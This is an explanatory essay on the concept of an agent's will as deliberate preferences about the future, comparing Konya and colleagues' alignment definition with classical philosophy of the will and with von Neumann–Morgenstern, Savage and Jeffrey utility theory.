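# An agent's will: deliberate preferences about the future and how they relate to utility

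## What is meant by an agent's will for the future?

In one current usage, an agent's will is the set of preferences about the future that the agent has reached by deliberation and that determine its voluntary actions. The idea comes from philosophy and overlaps with the concepts of preference and utility in economics and decision theory. Some researchers have recently used it to describe what governments, companies and AI systems ought to serve.

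A person's impulse, considered preference, prediction and action can all differ. For example, a woman has thought about what regular exercise would do for her over the next ten years and how many free evenings it would take up, and she would rather go to the gym four times a week than twice. She predicts that she will go three times. One Tuesday she leaves work tired, feels a strong impulse to rest on the sofa, and goes home. Over the month she averages two visits a week.

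Real gym members are much like her. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment with 1,248 members of a fitness centre in the American Midwest. When offered no reward for visiting, members forecast an average of 11.5 visits over the next four weeks and made 7.2. Their goals were about 3.3 visits higher than their forecasts. A goal is only a rough sign of what someone prefers, since people may aim high to motivate themselves, but the experiment also measured members' preferences in dollars. Members valued small per-visit rewards at more than they expected to earn from them, which makes sense if they wanted the rewards to get them to visit more often. By the more cautious of two estimates, they valued each extra future visit at $1.78.

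The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. Outcomes are the ways the agent's future could turn out. In the gym case, the woman could be fit at sixty after fewer free evenings, or less fit after more of them. A preference ranks one thing above, below or level with another, so merely wanting to be fit is not a preference. Deliberation is weighing possible actions by considering what would follow from each. An action is voluntary when the agent performs it because she chose to, and it is neither forced nor automatic. The woman's decision to go home on Tuesday was therefore voluntary, regardless of what she thinks of it on Wednesday.

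### Three conditions on a preference

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines a person's will as her "complete set of final deliberate judgments" of preference across all possible futures, which determine her voluntary actions. The definition is adapted from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In other words, her will consists of the preferences that result from deliberation, are about the future, and motivate her deliberate voluntary actions. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) repeats the definition almost unchanged.

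Konya and colleagues use "deliberation" to mean imagining the consequences of doing or not doing something and considering how much one wants or dreads them. The gym member's preference for four visits is deliberate because she formed it this way, unlike her mere urge to stay on the sofa. Because the test is how a preference was formed, the preference need not be noble or well informed. A craving for tiramisu can be part of someone's will, and so can opposition to a tax law based on the mistaken belief that it would raise one's own taxes.

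The word "final" in the definition causes some difficulty. Suppose the woman stops on the pavement, weighs a warm evening at home against a wet walk and an hour on the treadmill, and decides to go home. She has deliberated, if briefly, and going home expresses the last judgment she reached before acting. Taken literally, the definition arguably makes that judgment, rather than the ten-year plan, her will for Tuesday.

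The condition about the future is easier to apply. It includes her preference for having sound knees at seventy and excludes her wish that she had taken up running at twenty. Both are real preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that a preference held at one time can concern what happened at another. Liking Bach better than Brahms is one borderline case. It does not appear to be about the future, but it becomes relevant to the future when both are being performed on Saturday and she has to choose a ticket.

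Konya and colleagues argue that a person's will should cover much more than the first effects of their own movements, because technology and social organisation amplify what people do. Pressing a launch button can fire rocket engines, and a leader's remark on a social network can prompt a crowd of followers to act. They therefore let the will cover entire futures, including the properties of all the matter and energy in the universe.

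The remaining condition, that the preference motivate voluntary action, does the most to set a will apart from ordinary preference. A preference for a clean river over a dirty one qualifies if it leads someone to attend a council hearing. Konya and colleagues' example of a preference that does not qualify is one that shows only in how a person mindlessly swipes through a social network feed. Such a preference also fails the test of deliberation, so a harder case is a neighbour who has thought about the river just as carefully and ranks the outcomes in the same order, but stays at home. Her preference is deliberate and about the future, but on their account it is not part of her will because it is too weak to overcome the "activation energy" of a voluntary act, a term borrowed from chemistry for the energy needed to start a reaction.

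An agent's will therefore depends on how hard it is to act as well as on what the agent prefers. If the council took votes by telephone, the neighbour would vote, and her will would grow even though her ranking of the outcomes stayed the same. The authors accept this, and hold that tools which make deliberate action easier expand human will. They add that if the activation energy fell to zero, all deliberate preferences about the future might count as will.

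### Utility and expected utility

Decision theorists and economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A preferred outcome always gets a higher number, and outcomes the agent ranks equally get the same number. Older writers such as Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but contemporary decision theorists mostly use it to represent preferences. The preferences need not be selfish. A parent who would rather die than lose a child has a utility function that gives a higher number to dying than to losing the child.

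Numbers become useful when the agent does not know which outcome an action will bring. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Leaving the umbrella at home can end in two ways, wet or dry with free hands. Its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

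EU(leave) = (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4

Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, so the theory recommends taking it.

The calculation uses more than the order of the outcomes. If the three utilities were 2, 4 and 8, the walker would still like getting wet least and free hands best, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4. The gaps between the numbers must therefore represent how much better the agent considers one outcome than another. Such numbers can represent an agent's preferences only if those preferences obey certain axioms.

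### A remark about evidence

Konya and colleagues say in a footnote that will is similar to utility, except that it "can only be sensed from voluntary actions". The way they score an action is also similar. They rate how well each possible future accords with a person's will, then weight each rating by how much the person expects the action to change that future's probability. This is close to the sum in the umbrella example, but it uses changes in probability instead of the probabilities themselves.

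The exception, though, concerns how an observer finds out about a will, and observers can learn about things of the same kind in different ways. Astronomers learn a distant star's temperature from its light, while a cook can measure the temperature of soup with a thermometer, but both are measuring the same kind of property. So the footnote alone doesn't settle whether will and utility differ in kind.

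Even as a point about evidence, the strength of the contrast depends on what one takes preferences to be. Some economists treat them as only patterns of choice. On that view, utility, too, can be learned only from what people choose, and the contrast amounts to little more than the word "voluntary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgment that explains choices and is distinct from them. For example, people seem to have preferences between things they can never choose between, such as the prizes in a lottery, and one way to learn of these preferences is to ask.

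Konya and colleagues hold that sensing a person's will takes more than asking her. It requires a deliberate voluntary action whose effect on the future is mutually understood. A vote in an election qualifies, since everyone knows what the votes will decide. An answer to an opinion poll that nobody intends to act on does not, even if it is sincere and carefully thought out. The contrast between will and utility has some substance here, because the poll may be good evidence of a person's utilities and still, by this standard, be no evidence of her will.

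Voluntary actions don't directly reveal a person's will either, because they also depend on what the person expects. A walker who leaves the umbrella behind may not mind rain, or may expect sun. Konya and colleagues give the example of Alice, a fictional member of the public who rates a chatbot's replies to a user in a health crisis. She wills that the user survive, so she prefers the reply she predicts will help, but without medical training she may predict badly. If she does, her ratings will reflect her will poorly, even though she made them deliberately and in good faith.

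In the gym experiment, Carrera and colleagues offered members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in four weeks. The conditional offer was chosen by 49 per cent, which seems to show a considered preference for more exercise. But 43 per cent of those people also accepted an offer of $80 only if they came 11 times or fewer, which nobody trying to exercise more has a reason to do. The researchers attribute much of this to error in how people value such offers, so a single choice, even one that looks deliberate, may be weak evidence of the preference behind it.

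The three conditions give a better reason to distinguish will from utility. A utility function can represent any sufficiently orderly preferences, including snap and idle ones, but the will excludes those two kinds. The will is therefore a subset of the preferences a utility function could represent, though willing an outcome may still be the same attitude as preferring it.

### Why call it "will"?

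Konya and colleagues give three reasons for using the term "will" instead of just "deliberate preferences about the future". They think the growth of will through technology deserves its own name. Will is also tied directly to agency, and their project starts from the belief that humanity should keep and enlarge its power to choose its own future. Finally, they find it more inspiring to talk of aligning the future with the will of humanity. This third reason is a reason for a slogan and has no bearing on whether the concept is sound. The first two explain why the definition includes action.

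They avoid "values" for a different reason. In work on AI, the word covers a mixture of ethical judgments, norms and virtues, and much of what people will, as in the tiramisu example, has little to do with any of these. The closest term they find is "volition", which earlier writing on friendly AI used for the want that underlies a person's decisions. They regard it as basically synonymous with will.

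They write that their definition is meant to be practically useful and consistent with their reasons for wanting one. They have not tried to survey the literature on human will. They say the definition is not "authoritative" and is at best an approximation of some perhaps unknowable ideal. Aviv Ovadya, one of the co-authors, attached a statement of his misgivings about the paper's terms. He worried in particular that talk of "the will of humanity" could suggest a single body with one coherent set of goals. He also co-authored the 2024 paper, which kept the definition of a person's will but used the term "public will" instead of "the will of humanity".

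The definition's two requirements are in tension. Konya and colleagues want the will to be complete, covering all possible futures and settling what a person would voluntarily do in every scenario. They also want it to contain only preferences strong enough to produce action. But, as they point out, people perform a limited number of voluntary actions in a lifetime, and most possible futures will never depend on any of them. Someone may have a firm, carefully considered view on whether people in the year 3000 should speak many languages or one, and never face a choice that affects the outcome. The definition leaves unclear whether that view is part of her will.

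If a preference must actually move its holder to act, the will is patchy and covers only a small part of the future. The words "in all scenarios" suggest a looser reading, on which a preference belongs to the will if it would move its holder to act when she could. The will can then cover everything. But it would also include the preference of the neighbour who stayed away from the council hearing, because she would have voted all along if it had taken only a telephone call. Telephone voting would then reveal her will without expanding it, whereas the authors say it expands it. The gym member's case depends on the same choice of reading. On the strict reading, her preference for four visits is part of her will only when it gets her through the door. On the looser reading, it was part of her will even on the wet Tuesday, since she would have gone on a dry evening if the gym had been next to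 her office.

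## What have philosophers taken the will to be?

On the wet Tuesday, the gym member wants to exercise and also wants to lie on the sofa. Philosophers have long disagreed about what would make one of these wants her will. A want might be her will because she reached it by reasoning, because it was the last one she had before she acted, because she judged it best without qualification, or simply because it moved her to act.

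The disagreement is clearest when someone acts against her own better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* uses "better judgment" for a person's view of which option is better overall, whether or not that view is wise. Weakness of will is acting freely and intentionally against that judgment. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that this ever happens, because nobody who believes a better course is open to her will continue with a worse one. The gym member would be a proper test of his claim if she never decided in favour of the sofa and thought all the way home that she ought to be walking to the gym.

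### Desire shaped by reasoning

In *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC), Aristotle discusses something close to the will, which he calls choice. He reaches his definition by distinguishing choice from appetite, opinion and wish. Animals have appetites but do not choose, and a person's appetite can oppose her choice. Some people hold fairly good opinions and still choose badly. Wish is closer to choice, but people can wish for things they cannot choose, such as never dying or a particular athlete's victory. A person chooses only what she thinks her own efforts could bring about.

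A desire becomes a choice through deliberation, which Aristotle describes as working backwards from an end. A doctor takes healing as given and asks what would produce it, then what would produce that, until he reaches something he can do himself, which is where he starts acting. If a step is impossible, for instance because it needs money he cannot get, he gives up the search. Otherwise he comes to desire the step he can take because of the reasoning that led to it. Aristotle therefore defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power".

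On Aristotle's account, the gym member chooses her visits to the gym but only wishes for health, because people deliberate about means and never about ends. This makes it awkward to define a will as preferences that result from deliberation. Konya and colleagues divide a will into "terminal" parts, which a person wants for their own sake, and "instrumental" parts, which she wants because she thinks they lead to the terminal ones. In their example, someone opposes nuclear reactors because she believes they cause cancer, and she does not want people to die slowly and painfully. If Aristotle is right, she may have reached her view of reactors by deliberating, but not her view of painful deaths, so the most basic part of her will would not fit the definition. A fair reply is that preferences are comparative, so even if nobody deliberates about whether to value health, the gym member can deliberate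 about how much health to give up for free evenings.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, avoids the problem because he does not make willing depend on deliberation. In *The Objects of the Will*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he calls the will a rational appetite, meaning an inclination towards something that a person's intellect apprehends as good, whether or not it is good. A sick man can will health first, and only later, while deliberating about how to get well, will to call a physician. He can also will health without ever willing any means to it. Much of what Aristotle calls wish is therefore already will for Aquinas.

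Both accounts leave room for inner conflict. Aristotle says that the incontinent person, who gives in, acts from appetite and not from choice, while the self-controlled person does the reverse. The gym member chose exercise but gave in to her appetite for rest. She still went home voluntarily in Aristotle's sense, which is wider than the one used so far because it includes unchosen acts, such as those done from appetite or on the spur of the moment. The Catholic Treasury Network's summary of Aquinas gives the example of a Catholic who is hungry for meat on a Friday and wills not to eat it. If he eats it anyway, the case is harder for Aquinas to explain than for Aristotle. Aquinas holds that the will performs or commands every voluntary act, so the man's will must in the end have turned to the meat as something good.

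Aristotle's definition of choice doesn't fully separate it from appetite. Suppose the gym member gives in and then works out which bus will get her to the sofa soonest. She has reasoned from an end to a means, she desires the bus as a result, and catching it is in her power. By the definition, she has chosen the bus, so giving in looks like a choice. To rule this out, it seems that only reasoning from ends the person endorses can count, and the definition doesn't include an account of what it is to endorse an end.

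### The last desire before acting

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes rejects the definition of the will as "rational appetite". He argues that a voluntary act is one that comes from the will, so if the will were a rational appetite, nobody could voluntarily act against reason, and he thinks people can. He wanted a definition under which foolish acts are willed as much as wise ones. His argument is a little unfair to Aquinas, who requires only that a person see the thing they will as good. A hungry man can see a steak as good while knowing every reason not to eat it.

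Hobbes treats appetites and aversions as small motions inside the body, towards things or away from them. When someone considers an action, she thinks of its good and bad consequences and feels desire, aversion, hope and fear in turn. Hobbes calls this whole series deliberation. It ends when she acts or comes to think the action impossible. Her will is "the last appetite, or aversion, immediately adhering to the action". Suppose a gym member is walking to the gym. She thinks of her knees at seventy and leans towards going, thinks of the rain and leans against it, then remembers the money she has paid and leans towards going again. Finally she thinks of the sofa and turns for home. Only her desire for the sofa is her will, and the earlier appetites were inclinations. Hobbes argues that if every appetite during deliberation made the action voluntary, every aversion would make it involuntary,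 so the same walk home would be both.

Other animals also alternate between appetites and aversions, so Hobbes concludes that they too deliberate and have wills. In his view, a dog that hesitates between eating a dropped sausage and obeying its owner's shout has a will as soon as it acts. Aristotle would say that the dog acts voluntarily but does not make a choice.

An obvious objection to Hobbes is that if a person's will is the last appetite she had before acting, nobody ever acts against her will. A colleague of the gym member who also meant to exercise might feel a cold coming on and decide that she had better rest tonight. She has changed her mind, which the gym member has not done, but Hobbes has to describe both women in the same words because each one's last appetite was to go home. Nothing they did could count against that description, since he would call whatever desire led to it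 their will.

Hobbes faced a version of this objection in his own lifetime. According to Gonville & Caius College's *Philosophy in exile*, he and Bishop John Bramhall, both royalist exiles from the English civil war, discussed freedom in Paris in 1645 and later wrote down their views. In that written exchange, Bramhall quoted the Latin verse in which Medea sees the better course, approves it and follows the worse. Hobbes replied that the saying was pretty but untrue. He said Medea saw many reasons not to kill her children, but her last judgment before she did it was that revenge on her husband outweighed them all.

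On this reply, as on Socrates' view, the case does not occur. That may be right about Medea, but the gym member did not judge it better to stay on the sofa.

A Hobbesian can answer better from *Leviathan*, where the will is an appetite and not a judgment, so the two can conflict. Hobbes says there that how good an action seems depends on the chain of consequences a person can foresee, with the good weighed against the bad. The gym member's better judgment is her estimate of that chain over ten years, but her will, the last appetite before she acts, comes from being tired and cold now. So she acts against her better judgment but not against her will. The Hobbesian can add that if she complains that she went home against her will, she is disowning her own action, since nobody made her go.

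That seems a good answer to the charge that Hobbes must deny weakness of will, but it makes the will a poor guide to what would help her, since someone serving her will at six o'clock on Tuesday would offer her a lift home.

Konya and colleagues, who want governments and AI systems to serve people's wills, cannot easily use this answer. When they adapted Hobbes's definition, they replaced his "appetite" with a "judgment of preference". The gym member's final judgment favours the gym, but she voluntarily goes home, so nothing in her meets their whole definition. In Hobbes's own version, the last appetite can't conflict with the voluntary action, because he identifies that appetite by its connection with what the person does.

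### Judging without qualification

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, writing in 1970, wanted to accept that weakness of will exists while keeping most of what Socrates had said. He found two principles plausible. The first is that if a person judges one action better than another, she wants to do it more. The second is that if she wants to do one action more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will do the one she wants more if she intentionally does either. Together, these principles seem to make cases like the gym member's impossible.

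Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain his solution, which depends on a distinction between conditional and all-out judgments. A conditional judgment says that an action is best relative to certain considerations. An all-out judgment says that it is best, with nothing added. On Tuesday the gym member makes three judgments:

- Relative to the rain and her tiredness, going home is best.
- Relative to everything she can think of, going to the gym is best.
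- Going home is best.

The gym member's judgment based on everything she can think of is still conditional, because it connects an action with a body of reasons, much as a forecast connects rain with a body of evidence. A rational person would then conclude, all-out, that going to the gym is best. The gym member instead bases her all-out conclusion on the rain and her tiredness, and acts on it. Her judgments do not contradict one another, but it is unreasonable of her to hold them together.

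On Davidson's account, a want becomes something like a will when the person makes an all-out judgment in its favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1978 Davidson identified intentions with all-out judgments, and his weak-willed agent makes one in favour of what she actually does. Hobbes's last appetite has a similar role, since it also favours the action taken. But Davidson can also distinguish the gym member from her colleague with the cold, because the colleague took account of all her reasons while the gym member ignored most of hers.

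According to *Davidson on Actions*, a thesis on his work, Davidson thinks that when someone draws a conclusion from the poorer set of reasons, a strong desire causes the judgment without being a good enough reason for it. He explains how this can happen in one mind by supposing that the mind has partitions. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* objects that if the cause of the agent's conclusion is not a reason, she is arguably not free and so hardly to blame, yet a weak-willed person is supposed to act freely and intentionally. The critique does not treat this objection as necessarily fatal, but it faults Davidson for shifting between an agent who reasons badly and one who is caused to act irrationally.

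I find a simpler case more troubling, in which the gym member says to herself, with no conditions attached, "Going to the gym is best", and still walks home. Davidson would probably have to reply that she has not made the all-out judgment, only a conditional one that sounds like it, which is close to what Hobbes said about Medea. Philosophers who find this reply implausible can separate intending from judging best altogether, as Michael Bratman does when he treats an intention as a kind of commitment.

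### Wanting a different will

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), agrees with Hobbes that the will is whatever desire produces the action. He calls such a desire effective because it moves a person to act, or would if the occasion came, rather than only inclining her to. His definition therefore includes desires the person has had no occasion to act on, as does the looser reading of Konya and colleagues' definition. He distinguishes the will from intention, since someone can have a settled intention to do one thing and then do another because a conflicting desire is stronger.

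Frankfurt adds that people also have desires about their desires. He imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he may arrange things so that he can't. He therefore wants a new desire but not a different will. A person who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls agents with no second-order volitions "wantons", which include all non-human animals and very young children.

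He then compares three addicts with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist the drug.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. But he always acts on the desire to take the drug, so that desire is his will, even though he wants a different one.

The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. He can reason well and may deliberate carefully about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his craving.

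The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, and may be morally responsible for it, because his will is the one he wants.

On this view, a person has freedom of the will when they are free to have the will they want. Hobbes accepts that he can do something if he wills to, but he rejects this further freedom, calling "I can will if I will" an "absurd speech" (quoted in Pomona College's *History of Modern Philosophy Spring 2025*, 2025). The phrase makes sense, though, when applied to the unwilling addict, who can't have the will he wants.

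Similarly, the gym member's will was to go home, but she wanted to act on a different desire. The same may be true of some of the real gym members in Carrera and colleagues' experiment, who seem to have valued rewards partly as a spur to go. Economists have built models of temptation around such behaviour.

Unlike the addict, the gym member presumably could have resisted. Frankfurt describes their desires in the same way, so something else has to distinguish weakness from compulsion. A second-order volition also differs from a better judgment, since Frankfurt says that people can form these volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. The gym member could judge exercise better overall but, in a sulk, want to act on her desire to stay on the sofa. She would then have the will she wanted and still be acting against her better judgment.

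It is also unclear why a desire about desires should represent the person any better than the desires it is about. If it needs backing from a third-order desire, that desire will need backing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt replies that the series can end without being cut off arbitrarily. Someone who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has made a decisive commitment, which leaves no higher-order question open for him. Frankfurt may be right, but his reply suggests that the decisiveness of the commitment matters much more than the number of levels of desire.

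### How the accounts fit the three conditions

None of these philosophers supports all three conditions in the form that Konya and colleagues give them.

| What makes a want a will | Results from deliberation? | Is about the future? | Determines voluntary actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle: deliberate desire | Yes | Yes, within the person's power | Not always, since appetite can win |
| Aquinas: rational appetite | Not when it is for an end | It can be | Yes, but willing an end may lead to no action |
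| Hobbes: last appetite | Yes, and animals deliberate too | Yes, an action still open | Yes, by definition |
| Davidson: all-out judgment | It rests on reasons, perhaps only a few of them | Yes, an action | Yes, or very nearly |
| Frankfurt: effective desire | No | Yes, an action the person does or would do | Yes, by definition |

The conditions about deliberation and action conflict in cases of weakness of will. The gym member's preference for the gym came from weighing what would follow, but she acted on her preference for the sofa. Aristotle keeps a demanding idea of deliberation and accepts that its result sometimes fails to move people. Hobbes keeps the tie to action, and he can require deliberation as well only because he asks so little of it. In his exchange with Bramhall, he argued that even a man who kills in sudden anger has deliberated, since he has had his whole life up to then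 to consider whether killing was good. If that counts as deliberation, the condition excludes almost nothing, and certainly not the snap preferences that Konya and colleagues want to leave out.

Some version of the condition about the future fits all five accounts, but usually a narrow one, because four of the five tie the will to the person's own actions. Aristotle remarks that no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, and he would surely call a preference about the languages of the year 3000 a wish. Aquinas's account is less restrictive, because it allows a person to will an end without willing any means to it.

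Aristotle offers a small precedent for Konya and colleagues' argument from amplification, which lets a will extend over entire futures. He counts what our friends could bring about as in a sense possible for us, because their efforts originate in us.

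## When can a will be written as a utility function?

Once we know which preferences make up a person's will, we can still ask whether numbers can represent them. We assumed they could in the umbrella calculation, where staying dry with an umbrella had a utility of 5, halfway between the utilities of getting wet and staying dry with free hands. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that shows what such a number means and what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for numbers to represent them.

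### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, so a surgical operation can be a lottery, and so can a single outcome that is certain. Write p ≽ q if the agent ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q, p ≻ q if she ranks it higher, and p ∼ q if she ranks them level. The mixture αp + (1 − α)r gives her lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise. There are four axioms:

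- Completeness: she can rank any two lotteries. For all p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p, and both hold if she ranks them level.
- Transitivity: if she ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, she ranks p at least as high as r. If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good to her as one in between. If p ≻ q ≻ r, there is an α between 0 and 1 such that q ∼ αp + (1 − α)r.
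- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. For every r and every α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she ranks p at least as high as q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's.

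Take a woman with a bad knee. An operation will leave her with either a sound knee (A) or a stiff one (C). If she refuses it, she keeps the knee she has, which aches on the stairs (B). She prefers A to B and B to C. She would have the operation if it succeeded 90 per cent of the time and refuse it at 50 per cent, and at 70 per cent she is indifferent. Let u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Since she ranks B level with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, the two must have the same expected utility:

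u(B) = (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7

Independence extends these numbers to lotteries she has never thought about. Suppose a course of injections offers an even chance of B or C. She is indifferent between B and a 70 per cent chance of A, so replacing one with the other does not change where the injections rank. The replacement gives her a 35 per cent chance of A and a 65 per cent chance of C, and the expected utility of the injections is also 0.35. Every lottery over these outcomes reduces in this way to some chance of A, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

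The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and then adding the same constant gives a function that represents her preferences equally well. If v = 20u + 10, then A gets 30, B gets 24 and C gets 10. Expected utility still ranks every pair of lotteries the same way, and the gap between C and B is still 70 per cent of the gap between C and A. But B's utility was 70 per cent of A's and is now 80 per cent, so ratios of utilities have no meaning, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Squaring the original utilities would keep the outcomes in order but, as in the umbrella example, could change which option has the higher expected utility.

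The theorem does not show whether this woman wants a sound knee more than her neighbour does, because we can rescale each person's utility function separately. It also does not establish whether the 0.7 measures something in her mind or only summarises how she would choose.

Continuity is the axiom most at odds with a will that values some things above any amount of money. Suppose a parent prefers gaining a pound to gaining nothing, and prefers either to their child's death. Continuity implies that the parent would accept some tiny chance of the child's death to get an otherwise certain pound. Many parents would say they would never take such a risk. But they may drive the child across town to save a pound on shoes, which carries that kind of risk, so it is unclear whether they would still refuse after further thought.

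### Lotteries, acts and propositions

A surgeon can quote a success rate, but nobody can quote the probability that a particular river will be clean in 2060. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), therefore did without given probabilities. In his model the agent ranks acts, and an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. A state is a description of everything that matters to the decision and is not up to the agent, such as whether it rains. If her ranking of acts obeys Savage's axioms, it determines both a probability P for each state and a utility for each outcome. With a finite number of states, the expected utility of an act f is

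EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where the sum runs over the states s, and f(s) is the outcome of the act in that state. Preferences reveal probabilities because a walker who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry must think rain more likely than not. Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, what that outcome is should make no difference to which act she prefers.

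However, Savage's agent has to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including those that no action could bring about, such as one that leaves the walker dry with free hands in pouring rain. If a will contains only preferences that could lead to voluntary action, it is hard to see why it would include a preference about such an assignment.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in the 1960s that agents rank propositions, which are claims about how things are or will be. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give a simple reason for this. Someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and a certificate of ownership for a cup locked in a safe would not satisfy her. Jeffrey's rule applies to any two propositions A and B that cannot both be true, as long as the agent gives some probability to one of them being true:

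U(A or B) = U(A) × P(A | A or B) + U(B) × P(B | A or B)

Here P(A | A or B) is the probability of A given that one of the two is true. In an example from the notes, a picnic may take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose that the agent gives Alder a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.3, and Buckeye a utility of 4 and a probability of 0.1. If she learns only that the picnic will be in one of those two parks, Alder becomes 75 per cent likely, so the utility of "Alder or Buckeye" is (10 × 0.75) + (4 × 0.25) = 8.5. With the original probabilities the sum would be 3.4, which is lower than the utility of either park, only because both are unlikely. Applied to all the complete ways the world could be, w, in which a proposition A is true, the rule becomes Jeffrey's formula for desirability:

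Des(A) = Σ P(w | A) × Des(w)

Ranking propositions suits a will that covers entire futures, because an agent can rank a proposition such as "People in the year 3000 speak one language" whether or not her actions affect it. The same ranking also covers her actions, since "I take the umbrella" is a proposition too.

Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, but a will is supposed to guide action, so it needs to depend on what an action would bring about. Suppose that people who floss live longer only because careful people tend to floss. Someone would then welcome the news that she is going to floss tonight, although flossing would not lengthen her life. Causal decision theorists replace Jeffrey's conditional probabilities for this reason, and Konya and colleagues likewise weight each future by how much the person expects the action to change its probability. Jeffrey's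 numbers are also less firmly fixed than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because more than one pairing of probabilities and utilities can fit the same ranking of propositions.

### Keeping a promise

To represent an agent's will, a utility function may have to cover whole courses of events, or histories, rather than only end states. Suppose a man borrows £500 from his sister and promises to repay it by Christmas. In one future he repays it. In another he breaks his promise and gives the money to charity, and an aunt secretly gives the sister £500 in his name. In the new year, he and his sister have the same bank balances in both futures. A utility function that covers only those balances must rank the two futures equally, but he may care a great deal about having kept his promise. Adding his sister's feelings to the end state would not help, because she believes in both futures that he repaid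 her.

The theorem allows this, since an outcome can be anything the agent cares about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends such broad outcomes with everyday cases. Emily has no preference between a red mug and a blue one, but after buying the red one, she refuses £1 to swap it for the blue one. A utility function that covers only mugs and money cannot represent both attitudes, but one that also covers giving up something she owns can. Another person takes the medium slice of cake when the choice is small, medium or large, but the small slice when the choice is only small or medium, perhaps because he does not want to be seen taking the largest.

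If every difference between histories can count, however, it is hard to violate the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each exchange she prefers. Starting with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. This "money pump" is the best-known argument for transitivity. But suppose she treats "C, obtained by giving up A" and "C, given up for B" as different outcomes. Her preferences then no longer form a cycle, so they satisfy transitivity, though she still loses 30 cents.

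The philosopher John Broome suggests treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Under this test, whether a promise was kept would make two outcomes different, but how a stamp reached an album presumably would not. The restriction seems sensible, but applying it requires judging which preferences are reasonable, and the axioms were meant to avoid such judgments.

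Even a function over histories does not capture everything about a promise. Suppose the man can avoid breaking five promises next month only by breaking his promise to his sister today. If his function simply gives lower numbers to histories with more broken promises, it ranks breaking his word today above keeping it. Many people who value promises would still refuse. A function could represent the refusal by giving very low numbers to all histories in which he breaks a promise today, but tomorrow he would need a different function. An unchanging function is therefore better suited to representing a wish that promises be kept than a resolve to keep them.

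### When neither option is better

A woman is deciding whether to stay near her ageing father or take a job in Lisbon. After weeks of thought, she prefers neither option to the other. The employer then raises the salary by £500 a year. She prefers the better-paid job to the original offer, but she still does not prefer it to staying.

She prefers the offer with the raise (L+) to the original offer (L). If she were also indifferent between the original offer and staying (S), then L+ ≻ L and L ∼ S would imply L+ ≻ S by transitivity. But she does not prefer L+ to S, so she is not indifferent between L and S. Since she doesn't prefer either of those to the other, her preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

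One reply is that she does have a ranking but has not yet discovered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that some incomplete preferences are like this, and that more reflection would complete them in exactly one way. She could complete others in several ways, and nothing about her determines which. There may also be some she cannot complete at all, like someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

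Another reply keeps completeness and gives up the transitivity of indifference. The Encyclopedia describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. This explanation works less well for the job offers, because the woman notices the £500 and wants it. Unless she has failed to discover her own ranking, incompleteness explains her case better.

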